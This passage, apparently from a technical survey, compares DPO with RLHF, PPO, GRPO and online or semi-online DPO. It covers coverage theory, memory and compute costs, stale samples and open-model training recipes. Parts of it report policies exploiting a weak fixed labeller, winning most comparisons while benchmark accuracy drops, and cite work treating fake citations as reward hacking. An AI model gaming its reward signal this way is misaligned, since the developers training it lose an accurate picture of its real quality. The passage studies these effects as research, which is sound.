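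DPO has a clearer advantage when the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy model can represent the best policy. In that case, some error remains in RLHF no matter how much data is used. Nika and colleagues prove that lowering β as the dataset grows can shrink the corresponding error in DPO.

Shi and colleagues compare the possible cases with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

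| What the networks can represent | RLHF and offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both find the best policy | Also finds it |
| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good | May be no better than offline DPO |
| The best policy only | DPO is at least as good | Offline DPO already finds the best policy |
| Neither, with the same limitations | Equally good | Can beat both |
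| Neither, with different limitations | Either can be better | No general result |

In the second row, fresh samples with perfect labels may not be enough for DPO to match RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's. The policy can't fit all the preferences at once, and training it to predict comparisons may come at the expense of the responses that contribute most to the reward.

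*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example where DPO makes a policy worse than it was before training. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3. Coverage is excellent, because no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as the starting policy does.

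Suppose almost all the preference pairs compare y1 with y3. y1 usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which also makes y2, the best response, less likely. With β = 1, the results are approximately as follows.

| | True reward | Start | After DPO | After RLHF with accurate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| y2 | 3 | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| y3 | 1 | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

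More pairs in the same proportions would not help DPO, but a balanced mixture would move θ in the right direction. RLHF can do better because a reward model with a separate score for each response could learn all three scores from the few remaining comparisons, given enough data. Training could then set θ to maximise the average reward. The example doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO, because the guarantee assumes implicit rewards that are accurate on the data, which this policy can't produce. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables that absorb some of the mismatch, and it predicted held-out human preferences better than standard DPO.

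*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical theory, favours a separate reward model when preference data are scarce or the model may not fit them well, and finds DPO most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences adequately.

### How far the theorems apply to language models

Most of these proofs treat a whole response as one choice from a list. Several also assume fixed features and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum of the loss, but a language model learns its features as it trains, and developers usually stop DPO after one or a few passes through the data. The Bradley-Terry model is another simplification, since it rules out circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

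Gopalan and colleagues also point out that DPO might never produce the policy in the infinite-penalty example. As with the beach summaries, the policy that a DPO run ends with depends on how training proceeds and on what the responses have in common, and the theorem doesn't account for either.

The guarantees also describe worst cases, so a smaller maximum shortfall for RLHF doesn't mean that it will do better than DPO on an ordinary dataset. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for offline training uses a starting policy chosen to make learning difficult. But their experiments on practical alignment tasks agreed with the theory. On-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

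Shi and colleagues argue that larger experiments also fit their cases. They cite Ivison and colleagues' results as an example of RLHF beating DPO with a good reward model, and attribute DPO's early win over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model. But DPO also won that comparison when PPO used the true reward, which suggests poor optimisation, a problem that Shi and colleagues' theorems assume does not occur.

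## What does DPO gain by reusing fixed preference pairs?

The theorems are mostly about the number of preference labels, but a developer also has to pay for generated text and computing time. DPO needs less of both. It generates no text during training, keeps fewer models in memory, and can train on the same pairs any number of times. People often call this data efficiency, but that term has at least three meanings.

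### Labels, tokens and compute

Quality per human label is how good a policy becomes from a given number of human judgements. PPO's rollouts need no further labels, so PPO can use a lot of computation to get more out of the labels it has. In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training on new samples scored by a reward model beat offline DPO from the same human labels, even when the dataset was much smaller. DPO can therefore use less computation than PPO and still have lower quality per label.

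Quality per generated token measures how much the policy improves per token it generates during training. DPO generates no tokens during training, so this measure is most useful for comparing PPO, GRPO and online DPO. The responses in DPO's preference pairs still had to be produced beforehand. Quality per unit of compute measures improvement relative to all the processing, including generation, scoring and updates.

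Which of these gains matters most depends on prices. If a human comparison costs a dollar and a rollout costs a tenth of a cent, 30,000 comparisons cost $30,000, and the 256,000 rollouts that Ouyang and colleagues used cost $256. If a language model instead labels the pairs for a tenth of a cent each, the labels cost $30 and the rollouts make up most of the total.

### The case that DPO is sample-inefficient

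*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, argues that DPO needs more preference data than PPO. Its main experiment used 1,200 programming problems from LeetCode. GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models wrote the solutions, and LeetCode's tests determined which solutions worked. This gave 30,000 preference pairs, about 25 per problem. Before preference training, the supervised model solved 21.2% of 474 newer problems.

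| Share of the pairs used | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 80% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 25.8% |

One percentage point is about five problems, so the small gaps in the first three rows could be due to chance. The six-point gap in the last row is less likely to be.

According to the blog post, this is because DPO treats a whole response as a single action. PPO's value network estimates which tokens helped, whereas DPO must infer this from comparisons between complete responses. The post says accurate estimates would take at least on the order of mⁿ samples, where m is the vocabulary size and n is the maximum response length. This figure is far too high for a real network because it assumes learning about one response reveals nothing about any other.

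Sample inefficiency also can't fully explain the table. A method that learned slowly would still improve with more pairs, but DPO got worse and ended below its starting point. Other models wrote the responses in the pairs, which is often a problem for DPO regardless of dataset size. A larger dataset also means more updates per pass, so the policy may have moved too far.

### Memory and training time

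According to *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), a reinforcement learning step for a language model involves the policy, the older version that wrote the rollouts, the reference policy, and sometimes a value network and a reward model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. Because its pairs never change, a developer can calculate the reference policy's log-probabilities once, store them, and remove the reference policy from memory.

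DPO needs roughly half as much memory as PPO for its models and optimiser. Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen model takes about 2. If every model has 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 112 gigabytes each for the policy and the value network and 14 each for the reference policy and the reward model, or 252 in total. DPO needs 126 gigabytes for the policy and the reference policy, or 112 if the reference policy's log-probabilities are stored in advance so that it doesn't have to be loaded. These figures exclude the memory for intermediate calculations and for generating text.

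Much of this saving comes from dropping the value network, which Zeng and colleagues also identify as a memory cost of PPO. GRPO has no value network either, and if a program checks the answers, it doesn't need a reward model. By this calculation, GRPO then takes the same 126 gigabytes as DPO, whose remaining advantage is that it doesn't generate text during training.

Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time. A 500-token response takes 500 sequential passes through the network, while a training step can process all 500 tokens of an existing response together. In the PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, generation took more than 95% of the training time. Removing generation would make training more than 20 times faster if everything else took as long as before.

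Published comparisons of total training time depend heavily on the implementation. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school-level maths problems. An earlier team's PPO run had taken 864 minutes on comparable hardware and reached 50.3% accuracy. Online DPO took 218 minutes and reached 52.2%, even though it also generated new responses throughout training. Differences in software may account for some of that fourfold gap, so it doesn't reliably show how much training time the PPO algorithm itself adds.

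### Training on slightly stale samples

Noukhovitch and colleagues then reduced the time further by overlapping generation and training. In ordinary on-policy training, each has to wait for the other. Running both in the same software avoids the wait but is inefficient, because training software generates text slowly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the specialised library vLLM generated text 12 times faster than a standard training library.

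In the asynchronous version, some processors generate responses with the current policy while others update it using responses from the previous step. On the maths problems, this reduced training time from 218 to 129 minutes (41%), and accuracy was 52.6%. For a chatbot based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it cut training time by 38%. Both versions of the chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses.

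To test how well a method tolerates stale samples, researchers trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and varied how many batches it generated at a time. With one batch at a time, every update used fresh samples. With 64, the last update used samples generated 63 updates earlier. PPO's win rate after a fixed number of updates fell as the samples became staler, though one batch and two gave similar results. But all the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the supervised model, so stale samples slowed learning without much changing the win rate at a given divergence.

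PPO did best with fresh samples, but online DPO was much more robust to stale ones and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at 64 batches. Online DPO also trains on two responses per prompt instead of one, but a method that fine-tunes on the better of two responses did poorly with stale samples, which suggests that DPO benefits from comparing the two responses. Larger policies were also more robust to staleness, but larger reward models made no difference.

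Later work has found that training can work with quite old samples. In *Humanline* (2025), online DPO for instruction-following worked best when the policy generated new responses only once every 32 steps. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method reusing earlier samples matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code, and needed fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) keeps old responses in a buffer and trains on them with an objective designed for off-policy data.

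Very stale samples can make policy-gradient methods unstable. To correct for staleness, these methods can weight each response by how much more likely it is under the current policy than under the one that wrote it. If each of 500 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the whole response has become about 145 times as likely. The effective sample size measures the damage:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

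If 63 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 145, the batch of 64 is worth only about two equally weighted responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in this effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

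Asynchronous training has practical advantages besides speed. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single very long answer can hold up a whole batch when training is synchronous, and that looser timing makes it easier to spread training across data centres. *Periodic Asynchrony* overlaps generation and training without using stale samples, so its pipeline remains strictly on-policy.

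### What repeated passes do to a preference pair

DPO typically makes one to three passes over the data, so it often trains on each pair more than once. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), for example, uses two passes in each of three rounds.

Repeating a pair adds no new information about preferences, but it helps if the policy has not yet learned all it can from the label. However, the weight on a pair never reaches zero, so DPO continues to widen the gap between the two responses after it ranks them correctly.

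Suppose people would prefer summary B to A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point in reward. The dataset has only one label for this pair, and B won. Suppose also that the first pass raises the gap in implicit reward from 0 to 1, and that nothing else in the dataset affects it. If training proceeds in many small steps, the gap z after t passes satisfies

z + e^z = 1 + e × t

where e is about 2.718.

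| Passes | Gap in implicit reward | Implied chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 100 | 5.6 | 99.6% |

The first pass happens to reach the correct answer, and every later pass makes the policy overconfident. The gap grows slowly, but a small increase requires a large change in the policy. With β at 0.1, increasing the gap from 2.0 to 3.2 makes B more than 100,000 times as likely relative to A as before.

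Azar and colleagues proposed IPO partly to prevent this. Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)) when one response wins with probability p. The gap is 4.6 points if p is 99%, 6.9 if p is 99.9%, and infinite if p is 100%. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that with a single label per pair, the data are consistent with 100%, so the policy overfits however large the KL penalty is.

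IPO instead maximises the probability of winning, minus the KL penalty. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the objective, compared with 2.3 under Bradley-Terry. The probability can't exceed 1, so with β at 0.1 the best policy's KL divergence can't exceed 10. This objective leads to the fixed target in IPO's loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

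*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that the same argument applies to the reward model in RLHF. But in PPO, the number of policy updates doesn't depend on the number of passes over the labels. Ouyang and colleagues could stop training their reward model after one pass, before it overfitted, and then update the policy thousands of times on new rollouts. In offline DPO, every policy update uses the human labels, so training the policy for longer means repeating them.

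### Overoptimisation within a single pass

Overoptimisation can also make a model worse before any preference pair is repeated. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and a third offline method, SLiC, using seven values of β for each. All three overoptimised, as PPO had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the KL constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their highest win rate in the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

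At that point the policy had not seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the many policies that fit the pairs equally well, some of which favour responses outside the data. Limiting DPO to one pass is therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

IPO was less prone to overoptimisation and stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β. With 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no overoptimisation, but the 1-billion-parameter models began to overoptimise almost immediately with every method. A length penalty didn't solve the problem either, even though smaller models were especially likely to treat length as a sign of quality.

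DPO's usual training statistics, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, had little relation to the win rate. So a developer who wants to stop training at the right time has to generate responses from several saved versions of the policy and have someone judge them. This takes far less generation than PPO, but even offline DPO can't avoid sampling altogether.

### Reusing rollouts in PPO

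PPO can also take several gradient steps on the same rollouts. Tajwar and colleagues tested this separately from staleness, on their task where the best response is as short as possible. With the same total number of gradient steps, PPO with eight updates per batch did about as well as PPO with one, while using about an eighth as many rollouts.

Best-of-N training, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several samples, improved with a second update but got worse with many updates. Its loss always raises the probability of the selected response. As the policy changes, training on an old response again pulls the policy back towards the version that wrote it, which makes the policy less likely to explore.

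Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's better tolerance of repeated passes over a batch to clipping, which DPO lacks. Once updates have moved a token's probability to the clipping limit, that token contributes no gradient in later passes.

Clipping doesn't make reuse safe in every setting. Ivison and colleagues found that extra passes destabilised PPO on real preference data, where the task is much harder than writing short responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried two and three updates per batch in their asynchronous version of online DPO. For the two smaller models, this raised the win rate for a given number of generated responses. But the policy had also drifted further from the supervised model by the time it reached a given win rate.

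### A research agent trained offline

DPO saves the most when each rollout is slow and expensive, as with an agent that searches the web. *OffSeeker*, a January 2026 paper on an 8-billion-parameter research agent, reports that 50 steps of online training with GRPO cost about $350 in web search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 processors.

They chose offline DPO instead, using about 21,000 pairs of attempts by the supervised version of the agent. They list one pass over the data, but the 200 steps of 512 pairs they describe would be about five passes.

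DPO improved the agent's scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult web-search questions in Chinese, the agent scored 26.6, slightly ahead of the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, a larger agent that had used online training. However, most of that score came from imitation, since the agent had already reached 24.2 before DPO through supervised training on 33,000 filtered attempts, most of them by stronger models.

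*OffSeeker* also lists results for other agents before and after online reinforcement learning, which give a better idea of what DPO added.

| Agent | Method after supervised fine-tuning | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | Offline DPO | 47.6 to 51.5 | 24.2 to 26.6 | 10.6 to 12.8 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | Online reinforcement learning | 66.0 to 74.1 | 28.3 to 44.1 | 24.4 to 35.3 |
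| DeepDive, 9B | Online reinforcement learning | Not listed | 15.7 to 15.1 | 5.6 to 6.3 |

Online training produced both the largest gains and the only decline. The agents differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which method is better. But it suggests that OffSeeker's success comes more from good demonstrations than from any advantage of offline DPO over online training.

The developers put the search fees for OffSeeker's training at zero, which leaves out the cost of creating the pairs. Each task supplied at most four pairs from four attempts, so 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts. The searches would have cost roughly $140 at the average cost per attempt in the GRPO test. But unlike GRPO's rollouts, those attempts can be reused. The developers could try many DPO settings without paying for more searches, and they released the pairs so that others can do the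 same.

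## Can DPO recover what it loses by sampling again?

DPO saves time mainly by generating no text during training, but its loss works just as well on responses the policy has just written. Developers can therefore restore some or all of the sampling. They can build the fixed pairs from the starting model's own responses, sample during training only to measure the KL penalty, or replace the pairs with newly sampled ones, either in rounds or at every step.

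### Fixed pairs from the starting model

The easiest change is to have the starting model write the responses in the dataset. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and keeps the best and worst as a pair. DPO training then runs as usual. This helps because offline training works better when the policy could plausibly have written at least one response in a pair, as Tang and colleagues found.

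Sampling again adds one batch of generation and the labelling of that batch. Fast inference software can generate all the responses in parallel, and the developer can reuse them in later runs. The labeller can also be small. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained labellers with 0.5 billion parameters or fewer on part of a human preference dataset and used them to label the rest. They weighted each pair by 2σ(gap) − 1, where the gap is the difference between the labeller's two scores, so a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.76 and a gap of 0.1 gets 0.05. With 20% of the human labels, this method beat standard DPO trained on all of them, as measured by a separate reward model.

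The pairs still go out of date as soon as training starts, and the policy can still drift towards responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

### Sampling only for the KL penalty

HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) deals with the drift. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage*, an early version of their paper on coverage, proposed it after proving that RLHF needs weaker coverage than DPO. HyPO minimises

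DPO loss + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each step uses a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset for the DPO loss, and a batch of new, unlabelled responses from the current policy for the KL term. If the policy has started to write something that the reference policy almost never writes, that response will turn up among the new samples, and the penalty will make it less likely.

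In the beach example, the policy can fit the comparisons between A and B equally well whether it writes C 1.7% of the time or 99% of the time. HyPO's penalty distinguishes these two policies because their KL divergences are about 0.4 and 4.5. With a small λ, HyPO would produce a policy that writes C about 1.5% of the time. This avoids the 99% policy but is still far from the best one, which writes C 72% of the time, because the new samples have no labels and so provide no evidence that C is good.

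Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO's win rate was 46.2% and DPO's was 42.2%, while the KL divergence was 25 for HyPO and 45 for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 48.4% and 44.4%, and the divergences were 45 and 69. The larger model's results are better evidence, because DPO's win rate on the smaller one varied considerably between runs. However, a separate reward model scored the larger model's summaries slightly higher with DPO than with HyPO.

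HyPO needs no reward model or value network, so it keeps most of DPO's memory savings. But it has to generate text at every step, which is the slowest part of PPO, and its win rates were still below those PPO had reached on the same task.

### New pairs in rounds

Iterative DPO replaces the preference pairs each round. The current policy generates a large batch of responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Each round requires more generation and labelling, but generation and training remain separate jobs, so the developer doesn't need software that does both at once.

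*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that on-policy rounds can need far fewer labels than offline training. It also argues for keeping the original reference policy throughout rather than updating it between rounds. If the reference is updated every round, the changes compound, and K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. The beach example shows this with β set to 1 and perfect training in each round.

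| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference policy, after any number of rounds | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Updated reference policy, after two rounds | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Updated reference policy, after three rounds | 1% | 2% | 97% |

With enough rounds, the policy would write only the highest-scoring response, even if the labeller had overrated it. But in practice, keeping the original reference policy can also cause problems. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it made responses to maths problems more likely to become extremely short, and that accuracy fell when they did.

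### New pairs at every step

Online DPO refreshes the pairs at every step, as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two or more responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have a language model or a reward model judge the responses, and keep a preferred and a rejected one for each prompt.
3. Calculate the DPO loss on these pairs, using the frozen reference policy.
4. Take one gradient step, discard the pairs and start again with the updated policy.

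In Guo and colleagues' version, a language model is the judge, so the developer can change what training encourages by rewriting that model's instructions.

Online DPO still differs from a policy gradient method. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives a formula in which the responses are sampled from a frozen copy of the current policy, so each gradient step treats them as fixed data. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that lowering the DPO loss isn't guaranteed to raise the average reward. But the loss doesn't depend on how the responses were produced, which makes slightly old responses easier to use.

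Recording only which response won also discards information about how much better it was. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the policy's new responses and used the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning. The scores agreed with people more often than the language model's pairwise choices did, and in the paper's tests the method beat Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO.

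For a single pass over the prompts, online DPO doesn't have to generate more text than a developer would need to build fixed pairs from the starting model. But because online DPO generates the text during training, the labeller has to be available throughout, training may have to wait for slow responses, and every new run needs new responses. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two open models built by Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre. The 8-billion-parameter model generated 12 responses to each of about 243,000 prompts, or 2.9 million in total. The run took under 12 hours on 24 computing nodes, eight of which were used only to judge responses. The 70-billion-parameter model generated only eight responses per prompt, to reduce the computation, and still needed 144 nodes.

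### How often the responses need refreshing

The interval between refreshes can range from one step to all of training. Lanchantin and colleagues varied it in their June 2025 comparison of offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO, and called the settings in between "semi-online". At an interval of 10, the copy of the model that generates responses receives the latest weights after every ten updates.

The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and ran for 1,500 training steps. Each pair consisted of the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. For maths, each pair combined a randomly chosen correct response with an incorrect one.

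| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not listed | Not listed | 78.7% | 58.5 |
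| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

On maths, refreshing every 100 updates recovered essentially all of the gap between offline and online DPO, and the differences among the refreshed versions on Math500 are small enough to be noise. On the two chat benchmarks in this table, with GPT-4 as the judge, refreshing every 10 updates recovered most of the gap. The one clear exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where semi-online DPO scored 43.0 when refreshed every 10 updates and 49.8 when refreshed every 5, compared with 50.4 for online DPO.

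So the responses have to come from a recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the latest one. This fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO tolerates stale samples better than PPO does. It also makes sampling more efficient, because all the responses for an interval can be generated and scored in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this would suit agents whose attempts take a long time.

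No single interval will be safe for every run. An interval of 100 was too unstable to use in chat, where one pass over the prompts took only 32 steps and the training settings differed from those for maths. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) explains why the number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness. With an interval of S, responses are on average (S − 1)/2 updates old, which is 49.5 for an interval of 100 and 4.5 for an interval of 10. But how far the policy has moved in that time also depends on the learning rate and on whether successive updates point in the same direction, so a hundred small updates could move the policy less than ten large ones.

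Refreshing the pairs also reduced a side effect of DPO, the fall in the preferred responses' probabilities. Lanchantin and colleagues saw only a small fall in online and semi-online DPO, so adding a supervised term did not help. Using every combination of correct and incorrect responses, instead of one pair per problem, made no substantial difference either.

On maths, entropy collapsed in every version of DPO that sampled new responses, much as it does in PPO-style training. The researchers measured entropy on the sampled responses, which for offline DPO came from the unchanged starting model. Offline DPO therefore seemed to avoid collapse, but its trained policy could have narrowed without affecting the measurement. Collapse was milder in chat, where the reward model gave graded scores.

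DPO runs also often diverged suddenly, which the table does not show. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero.

### Exploiting a fixed labeller

Because online DPO keeps sampling from the policy, it can also keep finding responses that the labeller overrates. This reintroduces the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues studied in PPO, and a weak labeller makes it much worse.

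*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested online DPO on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with several labellers. One was a version of DeBERTa, a small text classifier chosen as a deliberately weak judge. In training for harmlessness, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with the supervised model according to DeBERTa, while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With a much stronger 8-billion-parameter reward model, win rates in one set of experiments were only about 50% to 60%. The worse labeller thus gave the higher win rate, and choosing by win rate alone would have meant picking the wrong model.

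Even a good labeller can cover only part of what the developer wants the model to do. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on chat prompts, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together, with a program to check the maths answers, gave 57.3%. That model also scored higher on both chat benchmarks than the one trained on chat alone.

Online DPO failed in a different way when Xu, Turki and colleagues applied it directly to the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, whose responses became short and brittle. They solved this by training on fixed pairs first, which the 8-billion-parameter version had not needed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also warns that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can lead to overfitting or degenerate responses.

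### Rewarding responses that the data has not settled

Online DPO still finds new responses only by chance. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, changes one line of it so that the policy deliberately tries responses whose quality is unknown. In each round, the current policy writes one response to a prompt, the reference policy writes another, ỹ, and a labeller picks the better one. XPO then finds the policy that minimises

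DPO loss on all pairs so far + α × Σ log π(ỹ | x)

The sum runs over all responses the reference policy has generated, and α sets the strength of exploration. The added term favours policies that make typical responses less likely. The DPO loss counteracts this where the labels show that typical responses are better than the alternatives. Probability therefore tends to shift to responses about which the labels give little information.

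This is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. In DPO's derivation, a response's implicit reward equals its true reward minus β log Z, and β log Z is also the maximum of the RLHF objective. A policy that gives typical responses very low implicit rewards is therefore acting as if much better responses exist. The policy gets a high reward if they do, and the next labels correct the mistake if they don't.

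In the beach example, when labellers have compared only A with B, XPO's added term favours the policy that writes C 99% of the time, the opposite of what HyPO favours. In the next round, almost every pair would compare C with a summary from the reference policy, usually A. C would win about 95% of its comparisons with A, so a few labels would show that it is better. If C were worse, the labels would show that just as quickly. With ordinary online DPO, a policy that writes C 1.7% of the time would need about 59 samples, on average, to produce its first C.

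The example also shows why one response comes from the reference policy. If both responses came from the current policy, nearly every pair would contain C twice. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both from the current policy can lead to too little exploration, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

They prove that XPO gets within ε of the best value of the RLHF objective after roughly

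C_best × log N / ε²

rounds, where N is the number of policies under consideration. This leaves out smaller factors and one that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. C_best is a coverage coefficient for the best possible data distribution, not for the reference policy. With two possible responses, a distribution that produces each half the time covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 2. XPO can therefore solve the two-response problem that takes online DPO exponentially many rounds as β shrinks.

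The guarantee concerns the number of labels needed and assumes that training finds the exact minimum. The added term makes that minimum harder to find, particularly when β is small, which is when exploration matters most. A language model can also produce an enormous number of untested responses, most of them worthless, so a bonus is useful only if the network generalises well enough to avoid trying them one by one.

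Xie and colleagues concentrate on theory, but an earlier version of their paper also reported a preliminary evaluation in which XPO needed fewer samples than DPO variants without deliberate exploration. Oh and colleagues tested a related method that chooses the most informative of the policy's own responses for labelling. It picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over picking pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own samples are already varied enough to learn from.

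Selecting informative pairs did protect the weakest model, Gemma-2B, when DeBERTa was the labeller. Random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while informative pairs lowered it by less than one point. These experiments are only indirect evidence about XPO, since they changed which samples received labels, not which responses the policy wrote. They also used ordinary chat data, where good responses are usually not very rare.

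### What published training recipes do

Developers of open models have combined fixed pairs, new pairs and reinforcement learning in several ways.

| Model | Before DPO | Responses in DPO's pairs | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly from recent versions of the model, in rounds | Another round |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Supervised fine-tuning | From the supervised model and other models | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
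| OLMo 3 Instruct (2025) | Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly from other models | GRPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B (2026) | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | From the current policy at every step | Self-distillation |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B (2026) | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | From a pool of 24 models, then from the current policy | Nothing |

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In each round, people compared responses from the latest models, so the preference pairs were updated as the policy changed, even though each DPO run was offline. Meta did not use PPO for the final models.

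The Allen Institute for AI placed DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It released a checkpoint of Tülu 3 after every stage, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions to follow the model from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The institute's DPO stages are short and offline. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the recipe reproduced in *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) makes one pass over 378,301 fixed pairs in 2,955 steps. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct also goes through DPO before reinforcement learning, and *WildTrace* (2026) follows the same order, with one pass of DPO and then 450 steps of GRPO.

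In this kind of recipe, offline DPO first improves the policy on a broad range of requests with little compute. Reinforcement learning then brings back on-policy sampling for tasks such as maths, where a program can check the result. Open-ended chat may benefit less from that later sampling.

Some developers have recently dropped DPO. DeepSeek trained the V4 series with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and on-policy distillation. The Apertus team kept DPO but reversed the usual order, using reinforcement learning on checkable answers first and then online DPO to improve qualities such as helpfulness. The 8-billion-parameter model also trains on its own responses in the final stage. A judge writes feedback on each response, and the model learns to match the probabilities it would have given that response if the feedback had been in the prompt.

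For the offline stage of the 70-billion-parameter model, Xu, Turki and colleagues collected responses from models of 0.5 to 675 billion parameters and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. They cite earlier work suggesting that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. They set β to 25 in this stage and to 0.1 in the online stage, but the two values aren't directly comparable because the offline loss divides each log ratio by the length of the response. For a 250-token response, a β of 25 in the offline loss has the same effect as 0.1 in the standard loss.

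Preference training raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. The larger model's chat score rose by 25.9 points, and its share of degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. These figures compare each model before and after all of its DPO training, so for the larger model they combine the gains from fixed pairs with those from new samples.
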